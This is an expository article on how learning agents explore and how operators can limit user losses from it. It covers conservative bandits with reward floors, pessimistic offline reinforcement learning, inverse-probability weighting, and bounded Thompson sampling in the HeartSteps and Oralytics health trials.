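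Splitting the videos has drawbacks. Both groups have a smaller selection than usual, which could itself make people less satisfied. The separation is also imperfect if people share videos with friends in the other group, or if a creator who succeeds in one group starts to make more videos for both. The method also doesn't suit services that have no catalogue to divide, such as a booking agent with the same few dozen conversational moves for all customers. The operator of such an agent could still keep the two groups' data separate, but each agent would then learn more slowly than one that learned from all customers.

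### Who bears the cost and who gains

The leakage between test groups also occurs between users of any service that learns. Microsoft's *Incentivizing information explorers (when they'd really rather exploit)* points out that people who use recommendations both provide information and benefit from it, and that each of them would usually rather benefit from information than provide it. A poor suggestion to one person today may improve the service for people who arrive next month.

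How unfair exploration is to users depends on what the agent is trying to learn. If it recommends an unusual film to learn one person's taste, that person risks a poor recommendation but also gets the benefit, provided they stay long enough. If it shows a new video to find out whether the video is good, the viewer takes the risk, while most of the benefit goes to later viewers and the video's creator. In advertising, new advertisers may gain more than any user does. A dialogue agent learning which question to ask next is closer to the video case, because a customer who books one ticket may never return to benefit from what it learned.

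#### Small groups

The exploration rule also affects how likely each user is to be given an uncertain action. Suppose a service has 10,000 visitors, with 9,000 in a large group and 1,000 in a small group with different tastes. The agent is unsure how well an action suits each group, and it needs 99 trials in each to be reasonably certain. If it explores until it has done so, about 1% of the large group receives the action, compared with about 10% of the small group. Uncertainty-guided exploration can therefore place a much heavier burden on each member of a small group, because fewer people share the trials.

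With three actions and an epsilon of 0.1, epsilon-greedy gives every visitor a 3.3% chance of a random trial of any given action. That produces 300 trials in the large group but only 33 in the small one, so the agent's estimate for the small group is less certain. If the action suits the small group best, its members may wait much longer to get it, and so receive worse service despite having the same chance of a random trial.

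The agent can reduce the small group's burden of exploration by generalising from the large group, if the two have enough in common. If they don't, its uncertainty estimates for the small group may become too low, even though it has little data on them. It would then stop exploring with the small group and keep giving them poor recommendations indefinitely.

#### New users

New users are another group about whom the agent is uncertain, and they have the least reason to be patient. In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) examined whether new users tolerate less exploration. They define saturation as the point at which more exploration no longer improves a user's experience. They used only logged data, from 6,040 people who rated films on MovieLens and 1,000 people who listened to music on Last.fm, and showed no recommendations to live users.

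The researchers trained four standard recommenders, none of which explored deliberately, and measured how varied each recommended list was. They sorted the lists into levels $Q_1, Q_2, \ldots$ from least to most varied. For user $u$, they took the average usefulness $\bar{U}_u$ at each level, where a list was useful if it contained the item that the person actually chose next. A user was saturated at the earliest level for which

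$$\bar{U}_u(Q_k) - \bar{U}_u(Q_{k-1}) \leq 0$$

More variety often brought no further benefit. On Last.fm, one recommender's lists became steadily less useful as variety increased, while another's improved at first and then levelled off. On MovieLens, usefulness changed less with variety. Users with short histories stopped benefiting from added variety earlier than those with long ones, and Ayiku and colleagues conclude that applying the same amount of exploration to everyone could disadvantage new users.

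That conclusion is plausible, but even if new users were just as tolerant, their short histories could make them meet the definition of saturation early. Suppose 10% of lists are useful at every level of variety. If a user has only two lists at each level, there is a 66% chance that none of the four lists at the first two levels is useful. The difference between the levels is then zero, which counts as saturation. With 50 lists per level, this almost never happens.

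The measure of usefulness is also limited because it records whether a recommender predicted what people chose without seeing its list. It doesn't capture the pleasure of discovering something unexpected or the annoyance of an irrelevant suggestion. Recommenders also predict less accurately for people they know little about, regardless of how those people feel about variety. To find out whether new users are less patient, researchers would have to repeat an experiment like Schnabel and colleagues' with both new and regular users, and record who comes back.

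## Ways to limit what users lose while the agent learns

Optimistic exploration favors the actions with the most uncertain outcomes. Some may be better than anything the agent has tried, but they may also harm users the most, and the agent can't tell in advance which are which. An operator can make the agent more cautious about uncertain actions, limit its total losses, or decide beforehand which actions it may explore and which users that exploration may affect.

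### Uncertainty as a penalty

A pessimistic agent reverses the sign in the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, so that it acts on the lower confidence bound:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \left[\mu(s,a') - \beta\,\sigma(s,a')\right]$$

In the earlier three-action example, A has an estimated value of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5, B has 9 and 3, and C has 2 and 0.5. With a $\beta$ of 1, the scores are 9.5, 6 and 1.5, so the agent always takes A. This protects users from the chance that B is terrible. But the agent then collects no data on B, so B's standard deviation stays at 3 and its score stays at 6. An agent given B's true value would get about 0.76 more per step on average, and the pessimistic agent gives up that gain permanently.

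Pessimism makes more sense in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed log and can't test anything. The maximum in the Bellman target tends to pick actions that the network overrates because the log hardly contains them. To prevent this, Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a target that subtracts the disagreement among an ensemble's estimates $Q_k$ from their average $\bar{Q}$:

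$$y = r + \gamma\left[\bar{Q}(s',a') - \beta\,\mathrm{Std}_k\,Q_k(s',a')\right]$$

Another common method uses the lowest estimate in the ensemble, so adding members makes it more pessimistic. The lowest of ten Gaussian draws is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 is about 2.5 below. B would score about 4.4 with ten members and 1.5 with 100. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) argues that this method often needs large ensembles and ignores correlations between the actions' values. It instead takes the worst case over a set of plausible combinations of values, which an epinet can supply.

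A longer log doesn't necessarily make a pessimistic agent less cautious. Chenreddy and Delage give the example of a cautious operator who always replaces a machine early. The log then contains little data on how worn machines perform, however many years it covers. A booking script that never suggests late showings leaves the same kind of gap in its log.

### A floor under total reward

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, let the agent explore as long as its total reward stays close to what the existing policy would have earned. Their example is a company that can't afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time. Let $\mu_0$ be the average reward of the default action, $\mu_{I_s}$ that of the action taken in round $s$, and $\alpha$ the allowance. The constraint is

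$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{I_s} \geq (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t \quad \text{for every round } t$$

The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the agent's budget, and each use of the default action adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to it. The agent doesn't know the other actions' true averages, so it relies on lower confidence bounds $\lambda$. Let $n_0$ be the number of times it has taken the default action so far, and $n_i$ the number of times it has taken alternative $i$. In each round an ordinary UCB rule proposes an action $j$, and the agent takes it only if

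$$\alpha\mu_0\,n_0 + \sum_{i} n_i\left[\lambda_i - (1-\alpha)\mu_0\right] + \left[\lambda_j - (1-\alpha)\mu_0\right] \geq 0$$

The first term is what the default action has added to the budget. The sum is what past trials of the alternatives have added or used up, and the last bracket is the effect of the new trial, all at their lower bounds. The agent uses optimistic estimates to choose what to try, but takes the default action instead if this pessimistic total is negative.

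#### A 5% allowance

Suppose a scripted booking agent succeeds in 60% of conversations, and the operator wants to try one new policy with an allowance of 5%. Each scripted conversation adds $0.05 \times 0.6 = 0.03$ bookings to the budget. The lower bound on the new policy's success rate starts at zero, so its first trial uses $0.95 \times 0.6 = 0.57$ bookings. The script must therefore handle 19 conversations before the new policy gets one.

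If the new policy actually books 70%, its lower bound rises with experience and further trials use less of the budget. The agent also applies the new bound to past trials, which restores part of the budget they used. If the observed success rate stays at 70% and the agent uses 95% confidence bounds suited to yes-or-no outcomes, the script handles about 580 conversations and the new policy about 190 before the agent no longer needs the script. The service loses about 58 bookings compared with using the new policy from the start. An allowance of 1% would raise the scripted conversations to about 3,900 and the lost bookings to about 390.

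Now suppose the new policy books only 30%. The agent needs about 90 trials to rule it out and spreads them over about 1,800 conversations. It loses about 28 bookings, or 2.5% of what the script would have made. An ordinary UCB rule would give the bad policy to about as many customers, but one after another. The floor only slows the losses, which gives the operator time to step in.

#### The extra regret

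With $K$ alternatives to the default, $n$ rounds and a logarithmic factor $L$, Wu and colleagues prove that regret is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

The left-hand term is the regret of an ordinary UCB rule. The right-hand term is the extra regret caused by the floor, and it grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. A simpler method is to use the default until the budget can cover any later loss, but its worst-case regret is about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ times the ordinary rule's, which is 33 times in the booking example. Wu and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has an extra loss of the order of $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ on at least one problem.

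In simulations with a 10% allowance, the conservative rule eventually did nearly as well as the ordinary one. An older method that had to meet the floor only in the last round had lower regret, but it fell below the floor early on, when an operator would be most tempted to cancel the experiment.

#### Stricter floors

Requiring a minimum total still allows a long run of poor results. After 10,000 scripted conversations, the booking service could lose 300 bookings and still meet the requirement, so more than 500 customers in a row could get a policy that never books anything.

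Other versions of the constraint are tighter. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the expected reward to reach the set fraction of the baseline's in every round. The agent can't build up a budget, so it can try a new action only if it can already infer from similar actions that the new one is good enough. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) applies the constraint to each episode. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) keeps a running total but counts the rewards the agent actually received, not their averages. For services with varied users, *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) uses the company's current strategy as the baseline, so the default action can change from round to round.

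### When an action changes what comes next

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to problems with several steps, where an action can look safe but lead to a state from which even the baseline policy does badly. For example, a booking agent might ask a seemingly harmless question that rules out the only suitable cinema. Returning to the script may not rebuild the budget, because the script has to continue from a situation it would never have led to.

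Garcelon and colleagues considered a floor under the rewards the agent actually receives but rejected it, since even the best policy could break it through bad luck. They compare the expected returns of whole policies instead. If every episode starts in state $s$ and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, then after $k$ episodes the agent must satisfy

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} V^{\pi_j}(s) \geq (1-\alpha)\,k\,V^{\pi_b}(s)$$

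where $\pi_b$ is the baseline. The agent keeps a range of models of the environment that fit its data. It finds the policy that would do best if the most favourable model were true, then works out how that policy would do under the least favourable one. It runs the policy only if the pessimistic figure keeps the total above the floor.

Regret grows only with the square root of time, with or without the constraint. In tasks with fixed episodes, the number of episodes in which the agent must use the baseline grows only logarithmically. In tasks that never restart, the time spent on the baseline can grow with the square root of time, which does not happen in the simple bandit problem.

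The researchers tested their method on a simulated warehouse that orders stock each month, using 100 runs of 70,000 steps. The conservative agent never fell below the floor at any allowance they tried. An unconstrained agent fell below it in a substantial share of the first 15,000 steps, especially when the allowance was small. The baseline already earned 0.565 per step, compared with 0.603 for the best policy, so taking risks could gain little.

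This method needs a table of states, which a dialogue agent doesn't have. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) looks for a version that needs no model of the environment and instead estimates from existing data how a new policy would perform before running it. In a deep Q-learning agent, any such check depends on the quality of the lower bound on the new policy's performance. If every member of an ensemble wrongly predicts that a policy will perform well, the agent will approve it and performance will fall below the floor without warning.

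### Logs, vetted actions and small shares of traffic

An agent can skip much of the worst early exploration by learning from logs before it goes live, as the news-app agent of Zheng and colleagues did. But Garcelon and colleagues point out that an agent can reliably improve on the old policy from logs alone only if that policy tried enough different actions, so some online exploration is still useful for actions the logs barely cover.

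An agent that will move from pessimism to exploration should also keep an unpenalised estimate of each action's value. Suppose it has only learned B's value with a penalty of one standard deviation, which gives 6. Adding a bonus of one standard deviation only raises that to 9, which is still below A's 10.

The operator can also restrict exploration to a vetted set of actions. Simple rules that exclude greetings, goodbyes and questions the customer has already answered might leave eight of the booking agent's 39 moves. If five of the eight make sense, the share of random moves that are mistakes falls from 87% to 38%. The agent also learns faster, because there are 512 possible sequences of three moves instead of 59,319. However, if the rules exclude a good move, the agent can never discover it.

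A third option is to explore with only a small share of users. Wu and colleagues describe this as standard practice at internet companies, but note that finding the best option can take too long when the differences are small. Suppose 5% of customers get a new booking policy and the rest get the script, which has a 60% booking rate. An 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 70% requires about 190 conversations in the small group, or about 3,800 in total. The same chance of detecting an improvement to 62% requires about 98,000 in total. The share also stays at 5% however well the new policy does, whereas a conservative agent gives the new policy more customers as the evidence for it improves.

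### The case for known randomness

Epsilon-greedy has one practical advantage that most uncertainty-guided methods lack. The operator knows the exact probability of every action the agent took, and can use it to judge a new policy from old logs. If $p_i$ is the probability with which the old policy chose action $a_i$, inverse-probability weighting estimates the average reward of a new policy $\pi$ in a one-step problem as

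$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{p_i}\, r_i$$

If the old policy took an action 1% of the time, each logged result of that action counts 100 times to make up for its rarity. This gives the right answer on average, as long as the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take.

Tiny probabilities ruin the estimate because a few results then carry enormous weight. Suppose a log holds 10,000 conversations, and the new policy always takes an action that leads to a booking 60% of the time:

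| Probability of the action in the log | Weight of each result | Expected number of trials | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.77 |

In the last row, the action has a 37% chance of never appearing in the log, in which case the estimate is zero. If it appears once and succeeds, the estimate is 100%.

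A UCB rule is worse still, because it gives its chosen action a probability of 1 and every other action 0. Thompson sampling randomises, but its probabilities are often hard to calculate with a deep network. If the agent follows one of ten heads at random, every probability is a multiple of 0.1, and an action that no head prefers has a probability of zero. Delight-gated exploration has a similar gap, since it tries actions that fail its test only if the normal policy chooses them.

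*Explore, Exploit, and Explain* (James McInerney and colleagues, 2018) describes a Spotify music recommender that used epsilon-greedy. The system shows a short explanation with its recommendations and draws its random choices only from a vetted set, the items that fit the explanation. Because the probability of each choice is known, the developers can reweight logged data to train and test new policies. However, the system doesn't direct its exploration to where it lacks data.

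The advantage largely disappears in long conversations, because the weights of all the turns are multiplied together. With 39 actions and an epsilon of 0.05, each exploratory move has a weight of 780. A logged conversation in which three such moves matched the new policy would have a weight of at least 475 million. Inverse-probability weighting is therefore a good reason to keep some randomness in a recommender, but a weak reason to keep it in a dialogue agent, unless the new policy differs from the old one at only one turn.

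### Bounded probabilities in two health trials

Researchers in mobile health have combined Thompson sampling with known randomness. HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk more. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the agent they designed for the app's second version, a 90-day trial for people with mildly raised blood pressure. Five times a day, the agent decides whether to send an activity suggestion. Its reward is the logarithm of the number of steps the person takes in the next 30 minutes.

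The agent estimates the benefit of a suggestion with a Bayesian linear model, in which $f(s)$ describes the situation and $\beta$ is a list of uncertain weights. Its probability of sending a suggestion is

$$\pi = \min\left(0.8,\ \max\left(0.1,\ P\left[f(s)^\top\beta > \eta\right]\right)\right)$$

The threshold $\eta$ represents the later harm a suggestion does by adding to the user's burden. The agent tracks this burden with a score. At each decision, it multiplies the score by 0.95 and adds 1 if the app has sent anything since the previous decision. An agent that considered only the next 30 minutes might send too many suggestions and wear people out.

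With the limits of 0.1 and 0.8, no result needs a weight above 10. Liao and colleagues chose the limits so that other researchers could analyse the data later, and so that the agent would keep exploring if people changed. In the first HeartSteps study, suggestions had become less effective over time. But under these limits, someone who was always available would receive at least 45 suggestions on average over 450 decisions, even if the agent was sure that none would help.

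The team also limited harm by stopping the agent from sending suggestions when sensors indicated that the person might be driving. To limit it further, they started the agent from what the researchers had learned in the first study, in which 37 people received suggestions at random with a probability of 0.3. This is a small-scale case of learning from logs first, using a log that the researchers had randomised for the purpose.

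#### Oralytics

Oralytics is an app that prompts dental patients to brush their teeth well. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial of the app that enrolled 79 people for 70 days each. The agent decided twice a day whether to send a prompt, and updated a single model from everyone's data once a week. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) kept the probability of a prompt between 0.1 and 0.9 in simulations for the trial's design. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) recommends the same kind of limits and leaves their values to the scientists who run the study.

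The deployed agent also replaced the hard yes-or-no test in Thompson sampling with a smooth function $\rho$:

$$\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\left[\rho\left(f(s)^\top\beta\right)\right]$$

In ordinary Thompson sampling, $\rho$ is 1 if the estimated benefit is positive and 0 otherwise. If prompts have no effect, chance results can leave the probability of sending one almost anywhere between 0 and 1. With a smooth $\rho$, that probability settles near $\rho(0)$ as the posterior narrows. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains that the aim is for a repeat of the study to produce similar probabilities. *reBandit* (2024) uses the same method in an app for reducing cannabis use. Smoothing makes the agent less decisive when a prompt has only a small benefit, but users lose little from a wrong choice in those cases.

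Known probabilities also made technical failures less damaging. When the system couldn't build a new schedule of prompts, it chose each one with a probability of 0.5. Users temporarily lost the benefit of what the agent had learned, but the data remained usable.

To check whether the agent had learned anything, Trella and colleagues simulated the trial 500 times, assuming prompts had no benefit in a given situation, and compared the results with the real trial. The agent had learned that prompts helped in the evening when someone had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. It had also learned that prompts didn't help in the morning when someone was already brushing well and using the app. A third apparent finding, about poor brushers in the morning, was probably due to chance.

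Neither trial included an epsilon-greedy group, so they show that bounded Thompson sampling is workable in a clinical setting, but not that it is better for users than epsilon-greedy. Exploration may not have been the main source of wasted prompts. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that when Oralytics sent a prompt and the person brushed in the same half-day, they brushed before the prompt 47.6% of the time. The app relied on brushing times that people gave before the trial, and it never updated them. A new randomised trial, under way in 2026, adjusts the timing of prompts to each person's habits.

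### Measuring an agent that kept changing

After a trial, an operator wants to know the agent's average reward and whether it beats the old policy's. The usual confidence interval assumes independent results. An exploring agent breaks this assumption because each result affects its later choices. For example, if a good action has a few unlucky early results, the agent may neglect it for the rest of the trial.

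*Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (Praharaj, Chang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem in 20,000 simulated trials of 100 rounds each, using three actions with average rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. The standard test statistic for the average reward didn't follow its expected distribution under either Thompson sampling or epsilon-greedy, so an operator who relied on it could find a difference where none existed. Knowing the action probabilities doesn't solve this by itself, because inverse-probability weighting can evaluate a fixed policy, but the goal here is to estimate how well a learning agent would do if someone ran it again from the start.

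They solve this by fitting a reward distribution for each action to the data, building a simulator from the fitted distributions, and running the whole learning algorithm in it many times. The average over these runs is the estimate. The confidence interval also accounts for how much the estimate would change if the fitted distributions were slightly wrong. The method needs no inverse-probability weights and works with any learning algorithm the operator can run in simulation. In tests that included data from a trial of payments for phone surveys in Uganda, its intervals were reliable where standard ones were often too narrow.

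The agent that collected the data must still have tried every action often enough for the simulator to be accurate. The method also covers only one-step problems in which all users are alike. For a booking agent, the operator would need a simulator of whole conversations, and any errors in the simulated customers' behavior would carry over into the estimate.
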